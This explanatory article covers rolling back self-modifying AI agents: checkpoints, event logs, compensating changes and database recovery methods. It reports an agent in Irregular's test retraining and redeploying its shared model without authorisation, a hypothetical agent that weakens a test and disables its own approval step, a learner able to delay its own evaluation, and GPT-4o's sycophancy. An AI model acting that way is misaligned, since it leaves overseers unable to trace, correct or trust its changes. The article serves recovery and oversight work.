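# Rollback and recovery in self-modifying AI systems

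## What a self-modifying system changes and what going back means

A self-modifying AI system changes the parts of itself that determine its later behaviour. Many agents do this. An agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment service. It can write itself a note, add a line to its own instructions or rewrite a tool that failed, and these changes persist after the task ends. A chatbot that begins every conversation with the same model and instructions is not self-modifying. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-modifying agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems.

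Some of these changes do harm, and someone then has to restore the system to an earlier state. With ordinary software this is routine, because the developer can reinstall the previous version. Self-modification makes it harder, partly because the changes are spread across several kinds of storage and later changes build on earlier ones, including harmful ones.

Many authors write "self-improving" or "self-evolving" for the same systems. "Self-modifying" is the safer word where recovery is concerned, since it leaves open whether a change was an improvement. On where the category begins, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, draw the line at writing. A system that only looks things up in a fixed collection of documents falls outside their definition. An agent falls inside it when its own observations, actions or feedback update something that it reuses later.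 They write the agent at step $t$ as

$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters, $M_t$ for memory and context, $T_t$ for tools and skills, and $W_t$ for the workflow that routes tasks. An update turns $A_t$ into $A_{t+1}$. The world in which the agent works has a symbol of its own, $E_t$, outside the brackets. Nothing in this requires the system to act alone: a person may approve every update and the system still counts as self-modifying.

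### The layers a system can change

For recovery, it helps to group the parts that a system can change by what someone would have to restore: weights and adapters, prompts and rules, tools and harness code, and memory.

**Weights** are the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn a model's input into its output. An operator can change them in place, or leave them alone and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights in a separate file that changes the model's behaviour. In the notation of *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026), the common kind of adapter produces the modified weights $W' = W + BA$, where $W$ is a weight matrix of the original model and $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller matrices produced by training, so removing $BA$ restores $W$. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that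 a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights without a training run and became 6.6 points more accurate on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen.

**Prompts and rules** are the standing text that a model reads before it starts a task. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code review a session it had finished, and it proposed a short instruction file naming the project's test program. Without the file, all five later sessions first tried a program that was not installed, and with it none did. The file also told the agent to run extra checks before finishing, and the median session grew from 88 to 156 seconds.

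A self-modifying system can also change its **tools and harness code**. The harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory and carries out its actions. Because the harness is ordinary code, an agent that can edit code can edit its own harness. An earlier research example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code base. A current example is Exo, an agent runtime already in production use. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edited its harness sixteen times during one run of an online role-playing game. Among other changes, it rewrote its combat tool to skip targets that it had repeatedly failed to attack.

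The distinction between a system's rules and its code is partly a convenience. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) treats the system prompt, the tools and the handling of context as one body of source code, with the agent's notes on its own changes alongside. Permissions are often part of that code too. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that makes three small edits in sequence. It changes a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval step for that tool. Undoing only the last edit would restore the approval step but leave the weakened test in place.

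**Memory** holds the notes, past conversations and facts about users that an agent stores and looks up later. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue for a wider category, persistent state, which also includes lists of open tasks, permissions, stored credentials and the conditions that trigger the agent to act. They want the wider category because a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse, and nobody would think of it as a memory.

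Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gives each layer rough scores from 0 to 1 for how easily a person can observe a change and how easily a person can reverse it. An agent's written self-description, which belongs with prompts and rules, scores 1.00 for observing and 0.95 for reversing. Memory scores 0.55 and 0.35, because a reviewer can read an entry without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. Weights and adapters score 0.15 and 0.10. Tallam presents these scores as illustrations, not measurements. The low score for observing weights seems right, since nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. The low score for reversing them is more doubtful, because an operator who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them exactly, and can remove an adapter by not loading it. The reversibility of a weight change seems to depend a good deal on whether anyone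 prepared for it.

The system also affects things outside all four layers that it does not own, such as bank accounts, other people's inboxes and other companies' databases. Ding and colleagues say that such external commitments are not internal records of the agent but must stay traceable to whatever internal state authorised them. A coding agent's sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with its own files and processes, is an in-between case. It is outside the agent but under the operator's control, so the operator can save and restore it. The operator cannot do that with an email that has reached a customer.

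### A change that nobody recorded

Somebody has to know that a layer changed before anyone can restore it. In 2026 the security lab Irregular ran a test that shows how an operator could miss such a change.

In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, one instance of a model powered a coding agent, and another instance of the same model powered the application the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented, and at the start it got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the application handled the queries. The prompt, which TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reproduces, gave the agent full shell access and did not mention training. The agent could access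 the application's code, the model's weights, training utilities and the means to deploy a new model.

The agent traced the wrong answers to the shared model, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and replaced the old model with the result. From then on, the application and all future instances of the agent ran on the new weights. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had weights and training tools and less often when the application's code offered a clear fix, and they did not reliably complete the whole update. Irregular worries that training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering but together produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised.

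An operator might run a system like this and keep no record of changes to the model. A month later, another service that runs on the same model starts giving odd answers. The operator checks what the coding agent did to the application, because that was the agent's job, and finds the application's code untouched. To undo the change, the operator would have to know that the weights had changed, when they changed, whether anyone had kept the old file, and which services had since loaded the new one. Copying a file back is easy, but without a record of the date and the two versions, nobody would know that the model had changed or which file to restore.

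### Two ways of going back

Suppose several people share a document, and on Friday they notice that a paragraph from Tuesday is wrong. They can go back to last week's copy, which removes the paragraph but also everything else anyone wrote this week. Or they can leave the document as it is and add a correction dated Friday. This keeps everyone's work and lets later readers see both the mistake and the correction. But the correction has to cover everything that followed from the mistake, and a hurried reader may read the paragraph and miss the correction.

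Reopening the old copy corresponds to a restore. A checkpoint is a saved copy of some part of a system's state at one moment, and to restore is to put a checkpoint back in place and stop using the later state. The state that a checkpoint covers is its recovery boundary, and a restore leaves everything outside that boundary unchanged. In Exo, for example, an operator can roll back the agent's code, its stored data and its sandbox independently, so a description of a rollback is incomplete unless it specifies which of these were rolled back.

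A compensating change is a new change that offsets the effect of an earlier one and leaves the earlier one on record. For example, a bank that has charged a customer wrongly adds a refund to the account and does not delete the charge. This approach suits a system that keeps an event log, an ordered record of changes to which the system only ever adds entries. The current state is then a projection, the result of applying the entries in order, much as a bank balance is the result of all the transactions on the account. Replay means recomputing a past state or run from the log.

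Let $s_0$ be the starting state and let the log's entries $e_1, \dots, e_n$ apply in order, so that $s_i = e_i(s_{i-1})$. Suppose $e_k$ was the bad entry. A restore returns the system to $s_{k-1}$, which undoes $e_k$ and every entry after it. A compensating change adds an entry and moves the system forward to $s_{n+1} = e_{n+1}(s_n)$, which need not match any earlier state. The new state should resemble what the system would have become without $e_k$, and working that out can be the difficult part.

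Either move can fail because information is missing. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study of undo procedures for self-modifying agents, gives the example of a change that raises a timeout setting from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the configuration contains only the 60, with no record of the 30 or even of whether the setting existed before. If it had not existed, undoing the change would mean deleting it. A witness is information saved before a change because the changed state alone would not be enough to undo it.

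Another way to prepare for rollback is to store each update separately so that it can be removed later. Adapters are the obvious example.

An audit trail is a record from which an outsider can reconstruct what changed, when, and who or what changed it. An event log can serve as an audit trail if its entries name the person or program that acted. A set of checkpoints usually cannot, because comparing two of them shows what changed but not who or what changed it. A descendant is anything made from a given version of a system, such as a copy, a successor model, training data or a memory entry.

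### The support agent

A company runs an agent that answers customers and can pay refunds. Over a few weeks the following happens.

1. The agent starts with prompt v1.
2. It adds a rule to the prompt: refund up to $50 without a receipt.
3. It repairs a bug in its order-lookup tool, which had been getting dates wrong.
4. A customer without a receipt asks for $40 back, and the agent pays it under the rule.
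5. It trains an adapter on the transcripts of its own conversations.
6. It starts a copy of itself.

Then the company discovers that the rule is letting people claim refunds for things they never bought. Everyone agrees that the system should go back, but it is much less clear what going back means.

The prompt looks easy to fix. The company can restore v1, or keep the current prompt and add a line that withdraws the rule. Either should stop the refunds, as far as the prompt is concerned. The company still has reason to keep the rule in its records, because an accountant may later ask why the agent paid out $40.

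The date repair came after the rule and appears to have nothing to do with it. Restoring the tool to the moment before the rule also removes the repair, so the tool starts getting dates wrong again. The company could drop the rule and keep the repair only if the repair doesn't rely on the rule, which a person can check within minutes in this case. If there were four hundred changes in between, it is unclear who would check them.

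Restoring a checkpoint of the agent does not recover the $40 in the customer's bank account. The company could ask for the money back, write it off, or decide that a customer who got a refund under the rule in force at the time may keep it. Perhaps it should treat an honest customer differently from a fraudster, but the agent's state may not include the information needed to tell them apart.

The damage to the adapter is hard to identify. Its training transcripts include conversations in which the agent paid refunds under the rule, and many more that had nothing to do with refunds. If the company removes the adapter, it loses anything useful the agent learned from the others. If it keeps the adapter, the agent may continue to approve refunds without receipts even with the rule gone, and nobody can tell by reading the adapter's weights. The transcripts also remain available for the next round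 of training.

The copy has the rule, the repaired tool and the adapter, and it may have made changes of its own since it started. It is unclear whether a decision to take the original back also applies to the copy, and who would have to carry that out. Taken literally, going back to any moment before the rule means returning to a time when the copy didn't exist, but the copy is now in the middle of several conversations with customers.

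## Restoring a saved state and discarding what followed

An operator who has saved the old version of a prompt can undo any later change to it by writing the old text back, which restores the prompt exactly. The same is true of anything else the operator saved, such as a tool's source code, an adapter file or a full set of weights.

Restoring an agent's saved prompt should restore its behaviour, and Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested whether it does. They built a platform at the company Uniphore that automatically repairs deployed agents, and ran the test on a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They measured the share of tasks that had the same outcome, pass or fail, before a change and after it was undone. Agents and simulated customers both behave a little randomly, so even an unchanged agent repeated only 95% of its outcomes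 between runs. An agent whose saved prompt had been restored also repeated 95%.

Then they hid the old prompt, as if nobody had kept it, and had the program that writes the platform's changes write an undo. Its three attempts repeated 75%, 83% and 90% of outcomes, against 98% for an untouched agent on the same tasks. The three were close rewrites of one another, so this is thin evidence about machine-written undos in general, but it gives a fair idea of what an operator can lose by not keeping the file. (Even the exact restore came too late for customers whom the agent had already served. While the changes were live, about 17% of tasks ended differently, over and above the normal variation.)

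A restore also works without a diagnosis. The operator has to know that the system behaved well at some earlier time and behaves badly now, but not which change or combination of changes did the damage. This saves a lot of work with a self-modifying system, because there may be hundreds of changes and no person wrote them. A saved copy also needs no new approval. Without one, something has to produce an undo and something has to approve it, and on a platform like Wang and Qi's the approval would come from the same checker that had just let the bad change through.

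The operator can also estimate the cost before anything breaks. People who run supercomputers have long done so, because their machines fail often and a long calculation has to survive the failures. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, give the expected loss per fault as

$$F = \frac{T}{2} + \mu_d + D + R,$$

where $T$ is the time between checkpoints, $\mu_d$ the average delay before anyone notices a fault, $D$ the downtime and $R$ the time it takes to load the checkpoint. The first term is $T/2$ because a fault strikes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Suppose an operator saves an agent every 20 hours, needs two days on average to notice a fault, and then spends an hour stopping the agent and an hour loading the old state. Each fault costs 10 + 48 + 1 + 1 = 60 hours of work. Saving twice as often would recover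 5 of those hours, while noticing twice as fast would recover 24.

Aupy and colleagues also derive the best interval between checkpoints, roughly $\sqrt{2C\mu_e}$, where $C$ is the time it takes to write a checkpoint and $\mu_e$ is the average time between faults. If writing a checkpoint takes 12 minutes and a fault occurs every 1,000 hours on average, the interval is 20 hours. Surprisingly, it doesn't depend on how long a fault takes to detect.

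A supercomputer can repeat the lost 60 hours and get the same answer, but an agent may have spent them learning from customers who won't come back with the same questions. The formula therefore measures the time lost but not the value of anything the agent learned.

An exact restore also depends on saving everything that has to work together. For example, an old prompt may refer to a tool that has since been renamed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a recovery package may need besides the prior configuration: the versions of tools and outside services, the settings that route requests, and whatever the old version needs to read the current memory. It recommends that operators rehearse the procedure, which seems right, since an untested restore may fail.

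### The success-story algorithm

In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the Swiss institute IDSIA, turned restoring a saved state into a rule that a learning program could apply to itself for as long as it ran. His *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (2011) traces the method to a 1994 report. The step-by-step account here comes from *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997).

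The program receives a numerical reward from time to time and aims to collect reward faster and faster. Its policy, typically a table of probabilities for each possible instruction, determines what it does next. Some instructions change the table. Before running one of these, the program copies the entries that will change onto a stack, a last-in, first-out store.

Every so often the program stops to evaluate itself. An evaluation ends with the program putting a tag on the stack that records the time and the total reward so far. The tags serve as checkpoints. Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$ be the times of the checkpoints still on the stack. After each evaluation the following has to hold:

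$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots$$

For each surviving checkpoint, the program calculates the average reward per unit of time from that checkpoint up to now. The averages must rise from each checkpoint to the next, and if they don't, the program undoes its newest changes until they do.

For example, a program at $t = 1000$ might have a total reward of 230 and checkpoints at $t = 400$, when the total was 80, and $t = 800$, when the total was 200.

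| Measured since | Reward collected | Time elapsed | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 230 | 1000 | 0.23 |
| $t = 400$ | 150 | 600 | 0.25 |
| $t = 800$ | 30 | 200 | 0.15 |

The algorithm starts at the top of the stack and compares 0.15 with 0.25. The rate has fallen, so it takes the values it saved after $t = 800$ off the stack, writes them back into the policy and removes the checkpoint. Next it compares 0.25 with 0.23. Because 0.25 is higher, it keeps the changes made between $t = 400$ and $t = 800$ and all older ones. It then adds a new checkpoint at $t = 1000$ and continues.

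Evaluating later would have changed the result. Suppose the program had waited until $t = 1600$ to evaluate, while still earning 0.15 per unit of time. Its total would be 320, so its average since the start would be 320/1600 = 0.20. Its average since $t = 400$ would be 240/1200, also 0.20. Because the average no longer rises, the program would also undo the changes made after $t = 400$, even though it had earned 0.30 per unit of time right after making them. The longer a bad change runs before evaluation, the more of the earlier good changes the rule can undo.

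The rule rests on strong assumptions, including that reward measures what the designer cares about and that a change in reward reflects a change in the policy. If the task had become harder at $t = 800$ for reasons unrelated to the program, the rate would have fallen in the same way and the program would have discarded harmless changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the method makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

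Time never restarts in this method, so the program has only one observation of each past change, the average reward since that change, and has to assume that what has helped so far will keep helping. The clock includes the time the program spends learning and testing itself, so a change that brings more reward but takes very long to compute can still fail.

Choosing when to evaluate is difficult because some rewards arrive late. Schmidhuber and colleagues let the policy influence the timing. In one version, the program has an instruction that delays the next evaluation until a set number of further rewards have arrived. They note that this can temporarily keep the learner's changes from being undone. This is harmless for a program searching mazes, but it gives the system some control over its own recovery.

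In experiments, the rule undid most of the program's changes to itself. In one task, the program searched a maze for a growing set of goals and learned from each success. After finding the fifth goal, it had tuned its search too closely to that goal's shortest solution. Reward became scarce, the algorithm undid several changes, and the search reached the sixth goal sooner. Over the whole run, learning took about 873,000 steps with the undo rule and about 1.82 million without it, at each method's best settings. At the end, 63 modifications were still in force with the rule, compared with 996 without it. In another experiment, on learning mathematical functions, about 200 of some 500,000 self-modifications survived.

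### An archive of variants

Schmidhuber later proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. His *Goedel Machines* notes that the success-story algorithm only measures usefulness and does not prove it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, also relies on measurement instead of proof.

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from one simple coding agent. In each round it picks an agent from its archive, and that agent studies the logs of its own failed tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then scores the new agent on programming tasks. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins its parent in the archive; otherwise the system discards it. An agent is more likely to be picked if it scores well and less likely if it has many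 offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance. After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the starting agent.

The system keeps a bad variant in its archive and builds on another one, so strictly speaking it restores nothing. This has an advantage over immediately deleting every variant that scores worse than its parent, because that rule would have deleted two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with no archive, in which each agent builds on the latest one that can still edit code. A single poor modification made later improvements harder in that version, and the full system outperformed it.

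Abandoning a branch is easy partly because Zhang and colleagues ran the variants in sandboxes on benchmark tasks and did not deploy any of them in real development work. An abandoned variant therefore leaves behind only a folder of code. A single run on SWE-bench still took about two weeks.

Keeping a good version in an archive doesn't help if the system keeps choosing a bad one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, found this problem when they reused the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating the archive. Their agents had to check permissions before acting, and editing models tried to make the agents cheaper to run. One way to do this was to reuse the result of an earlier permission check instead of repeating it. That was safe until the researchers introduced a new kind of permission, which someone elsewhere could withdraw without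 changing the agent's stored copy.

In 22 of 48 runs, selection by the old scores kept choosing an unsafe program through all 100 rounds, although the archive in each of those runs contained a correct one. When the researchers rescored the stored programs under the new conditions after round 20 and continued the search to round 60, none of the 48 runs ended with a program that was unsafe on the original tests, but three ended with one that was unsafe on tests with new combinations of events. Some of the programs that had most recently passed the old tests failed the new ones, so an operator who restores the last version that passed has to test it again under current conditions.

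### Checkpoints in a working agent

Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* documents the restore feature in the company's Hermes Agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The feature is off by default because most users never roll back and the copies take up space. When it is on, Hermes saves the project folder before it writes to a file or runs a destructive command such as a deletion, at most once per folder in each turn of the conversation. It keeps the copies in a separate store, so the user's own version history stays untouched.

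When the user asks for a rollback to a given checkpoint, Hermes goes through four steps.

1. It confirms that the checkpoint exists.
2. It takes a snapshot of the current state.
3. It puts the old files back.
4. It removes the last turn of the conversation, so that the model doesn't go on believing in edits that are no longer there.

The snapshot in step 2 is a small feature and probably the best idea in the design, because it makes the restore reversible. A user who picked the wrong checkpoint can return to where they were, and one who needs something from the discarded state can retrieve it. Discarding the later state therefore takes it out of use without destroying it.

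By default, Hermes also preserves the user's changes when it restores a checkpoint. It keeps a ledger with a fingerprint of every file as the agent last wrote it. If a file no longer matches its fingerprint, Hermes leaves it alone and lists it for the user. This loses some of the exactness that makes restoring attractive, because the agent's files may now date from ten o'clock and the user's from noon, a combination that nobody has ever run. The user can instead choose a full restore, which overwrites everything the checkpoint covers.

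Hermes skips files over 10 megabytes, which in practice leaves out most model weights, and it takes no checkpoints when the agent works inside a container. If a snapshot fails, the agent makes its change anyway. That is reasonable for a coding assistant, but a user who relies on the feature should check the list of checkpoints occasionally.

### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

The best-documented restore of a deployed model took place in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, a pattern that researchers call sycophancy. People at OpenAI made the update, not the model, although part of the training signal came from users' reactions to the model's answers. The restore would have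 worked the same way if the model had modified itself.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began rolling out the sycophantic ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because moving the whole service at once could have made it unstable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) adds that free users got the old model back first, and that paying subscribers were still waiting when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the rollback on Tuesday.

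A saved version was useful because OpenAI's checks before launch had missed the fault in the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in a trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

The episode also shows the advantage of rolling back before diagnosing the fault. The update bundled several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. On May 2, days after the rollback, OpenAI could offer only an early assessment that the changes together may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Had the company needed to know which change to remove,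 the flattering model might have stayed in service much longer. But the rollback also discarded everything useful in the update.

Correcting a fault with an update instead of a rollback carries a different risk, because the updated model may have new faults. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, which serves ChatGPT's free users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures. The update changed both length and tone, so the reduction in flattery may not have caused the errors. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it had already seen that model's faults in use.

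### The support agent goes back

Suppose the company with the refund problem has a checkpoint of its support agent from just before the agent wrote the rule. It stops the agent, loads the checkpoint and restarts the agent. The prompt is v1 again, so the agent no longer pays refunds without a receipt, and the company doesn't need to find out how the rule got there.

Restoring the saved state removed the date repair along with the rule, so the system may now tell a customer who bought a kettle last week that the return period ended last year. The adapter is no longer in use either.

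If the company took a snapshot before the restore, as Hermes does, it can copy the repaired tool from the discarded state, test it with prompt v1 and put it back. This works well for a single repair that people remember. But the company has to check whether each additional change it wants to recover depended on the rule, and as the changes add up, this becomes the diagnosis that the restore was meant to avoid.

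The success-story algorithm might not have helped here. If the company had used customer ratings as the reward, easy refunds would probably have raised them, and the algorithm would have kept the rule at every evaluation. It would be more likely to undo the rule if each refund counted as a cost, but the company would have had to think of that beforehand.

### Late discovery, lost work and lost evidence

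A checkpoint is only useful if it predates the fault. If a fault goes unnoticed for a week, every checkpoint from that week contains it, and an operator who loads the latest one has restored the problem. So the operator needs several checkpoints, and needs them to reach back far enough. Aupy and colleagues work out how many. If the operator keeps the last $k$ checkpoints, taken at intervals of $T$, and the delay in noticing follows an exponential distribution with mean $\mu_d$, then the chance that a fault comes to light too late is at most

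$$e^{-(k-1)T/\mu_d}.$$

If a system saves a checkpoint every 20 hours and errors take an average of 48 hours to detect, keeping the last five checkpoints leaves up to a 19% chance that all of them were saved after the error. Keeping ten reduces that chance to about 2%. If no earlier checkpoint remains, the system has to restart from the beginning, which means a supercomputer repeats its calculation but a self-modifying agent loses everything it has learned.

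Storage limits make it harder to recover from a slow fault, because systems tend to delete the oldest copies first and those are the ones most likely to predate the fault. Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project unless the user changes the setting, and a busy agent can use them up in about 20 turns of conversation. Providers of large models also face capacity limits. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI generally retires models two generations back, which frees computing power for newer ones, and GPT-4o has been retired. A company may well keep a retired model's weights, but it would also need the hardware to serve the model again to hundreds of millions of people.

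Aupy and colleagues recommend checking the state right before saving it, so that the operator always has a checkpoint known to be good. A checksum can detect corrupted data in a calculation, but there is no equivalent test for good behaviour. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, would have passed the checks that OpenAI had at the time.

Lost work is harder to avoid, because restoring a saved state discards what came after it. An operator can reduce the loss by going back no further than necessary. In the experiments of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, returning to the original program was always safe but gave up every saving that later versions had made. They also tried searching the history for a program that passed the current tests, and pausing the agent if there was none. In their main comparison, this method kept the final programs fully correct and still cut the cost of running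 them by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests. It required a full history and a test suite they could trust, and many operators have neither.

The state that an operator discards is also the evidence of what went wrong. The success-story algorithm keeps none of it. Once the program undoes a change, the stack holds no record of that change, and the program can make the same mistake again. An operator can lose the evidence by accident by restoring a whole disk that contains the event log. The support agent would then have no record of the refund rule, when it took effect or who could have stopped it, even though the company's bank statement would still show $40 paid to a customer without a receipt. Operators can easily prevent this by keeping the log outside the recovery boundary and having the restore add an entry to it.

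## Appending a compensating change and keeping the history

An operator who restores a checkpoint and logs the restore must maintain both the saved copies and the log. Some systems instead keep the log as the primary record and compute everything else from it. In a self-modifying agent built this way, the entries are the agent's changes to itself, and an undo is added as another entry.

### Computing the state from a log

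Software developers call this event sourcing. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) uses the example of a program that tracks ships. An ordinary program overwrites a ship's location when the ship moves, so after the King Roy has sailed from San Francisco to Hong Kong, the program contains only "Hong Kong". An event-sourced program stores the departure and the arrival as entries and works out the location from them. Every change has to be stored as an entry, because if the program changes some of its state directly, the full state can't be rebuilt from the history.

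Let $s_n$ be the state after $n$ entries. Then

$$s_n = f(s_{n-1}, e_n),$$

where $e_n$ is the newest entry and $f$ is the program that applies entries to the state. Programmers call this a fold over the log. A program that stops after entry $k$ gets the state as it was then. A complete log therefore contains every past state, including those from before a fault that is older than every checkpoint, and the operator doesn't have to decide in advance which moments to save.

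Fowler also describes correcting a past error by replacing the wrong entry with the right one and replaying everything after it. This gives a bank account the balance it would have had without the mistake. Replaying an agent's entries may not give the state it would have reached, because the agent might have written different later entries if it had never made the faulty one.

A log also helps when a program hasn't saved the information it needs to undo a change. In Fowler's example, a program can reverse "add $10 to Martin's account" by subtracting $10, but to reverse "set Martin's account to $110" it needs the old balance. If nobody saved that balance, the program can recompute it from the earlier log entries.

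The program $f$ needs special care when the system can modify itself. Suppose an agent edits the code that merges new notes into its memory. The same log now produces a different memory, and replaying last month's entries may produce a state that never existed. Fowler suggests, while admitting this is speculation, recording changes to such code in the log, so that a replay can apply each old entry with the code in use when it was recorded. The alternative is to prevent the agent from modifying $f$.

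### Two ways to undo the refund rule

Suppose the support agent had kept an event log from the start. Its entries would be (1) prompt v1, (2) the refund rule, (3) the date repair, (4) the $40 refund, (5) the adapter and (6) the copy. The company could undo the rule by adding one of two kinds of entry as entry 7.

An offsetting entry would read "withdraw the rule added in entry 2". When $f$ reaches this entry, it removes the rule from the prompt and leaves everything else alone. This is safer than adding a sentence to the prompt that cancels the rule, because the model would then read both and might still follow the rule.

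A rewind marker at entry 7 would read "go back to entry 1". When $f$ reaches the marker, it sets $s_7 = s_1$, so the current state no longer reflects entries 2 to 6. Whatever the agent does next becomes entry 8 and builds on $s_1$.

| | After an offsetting entry | After a rewind marker |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rule | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Date repair | in force | no longer in force |
| Adapter | loaded | not loaded |
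| Entries 2 to 6 | readable | readable |
| The $40 | with the customer | with the customer |
| The copy of the agent | still running | still running |

The rewind marker produces the same state as restoring a checkpoint, so it also undoes the date repair. But the repair is still in entry 3, so the company can apply it again as entry 8. If the rewind turns out to be a mistake, another entry can reverse it. Being able to return to an earlier state without destroying any history is probably the strongest argument for keeping a log.

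The log also helps an accountant who asks why the agent paid out $40. Entry 2 contains the rule that allowed the payment, entry 4 contains the payment, and entry 7 contains the rule's withdrawal, with the date and the name of the person who decided on it. Entry 7 also includes the reason if that person wrote it down.

### How databases undo changes

Databases have used logs to undo changes for decades, and their designers ran into problems that an agent's operator will also face. A database groups changes into transactions, such as taking money from one account and putting it into another, and either all the changes in a transaction should take effect or none should. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method from IBM that does this with a log. The database writes a log record before it overwrites the old data on disk, so the information needed for an undo is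 always there.

When ARIES undoes a change, it logs the undo as well, in what Mohan and colleagues call a compensation log record. For example, a transaction makes changes 1, 2 and 3, then undoes 3 and 2, and then makes changes 4 and 5. The log reads

$$1,\; 2,\; 3,\; 3',\; 2',\; 4,\; 5,$$

where $3'$ and $2'$ are the compensation records. Each compensation record also contains a pointer to the next change that the database would have to undo, so $3'$ points to 2.

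The pointers are there because a computer can crash halfway through an undo. After a crash, ARIES first repeats history by reapplying every logged change that had not yet reached the disk, including the undos. This restores the database to its state at the moment of the crash. ARIES then follows the pointer in the latest compensation record and undoes only what remains. Some other systems of the time could undo the same change several times, or undo their own undos, and Mohan and colleagues report that this caused severe problems for customers. An agent's undo could also stop halfway, after changing the prompt but before changing the tool that the prompt refers to.

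An undo in ARIES doesn't have to be the exact inverse of the original change. One transaction may add a key to page 10 of an index, and another may then move it to page 20. To undo the addition, the database finds the key on page 20 and deletes it there, because restoring page 10 to its earlier state would leave the key in the index.

ARIES mostly deals with transactions that have not finished. Some transactions take so long that other work can't wait for them, and Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting these into a sequence of shorter ones, $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, with other transactions free to run in between. They called such a sequence a saga. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions run to make up for the part that did. If each $T_i$ has a compensating transaction $C_i$, undoing a whole saga means running

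$$C_n, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

Compensating changes run in reverse order because later steps may rely on earlier ones. A shop that has reserved an item, charged a card and booked a courier would cancel the courier, refund the card and release the item. According to The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern*, developers rediscovered the idea almost three decades later for applications made of several services, each with its own database, where no single transaction can cover them all. An agent that works through other companies' services faces a similar limit.

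If other transactions have run since the original one, a compensating transaction can restore the meaning of the earlier state but often can't restore the exact state. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer who returns a purchase. The sale may have led the shop to reorder from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. Whether to cancel the order or remove the customer from the list depends on the shop's policy and can't be determined from the database alone.

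They also give an example in which a flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the system has rejected 10 requests. One customer reserves the last 5 seats. Another asks for 3, and the system rejects the request, bringing the total to 11 rejections. The first customer's reservation then has to be undone, so the compensating transaction subtracts 5, leaving 95 reservations and 11 rejections. If the first reservation had never happened, the flight would have 98 reservations and 10 rejections, and the second customer would have their 3 seats.

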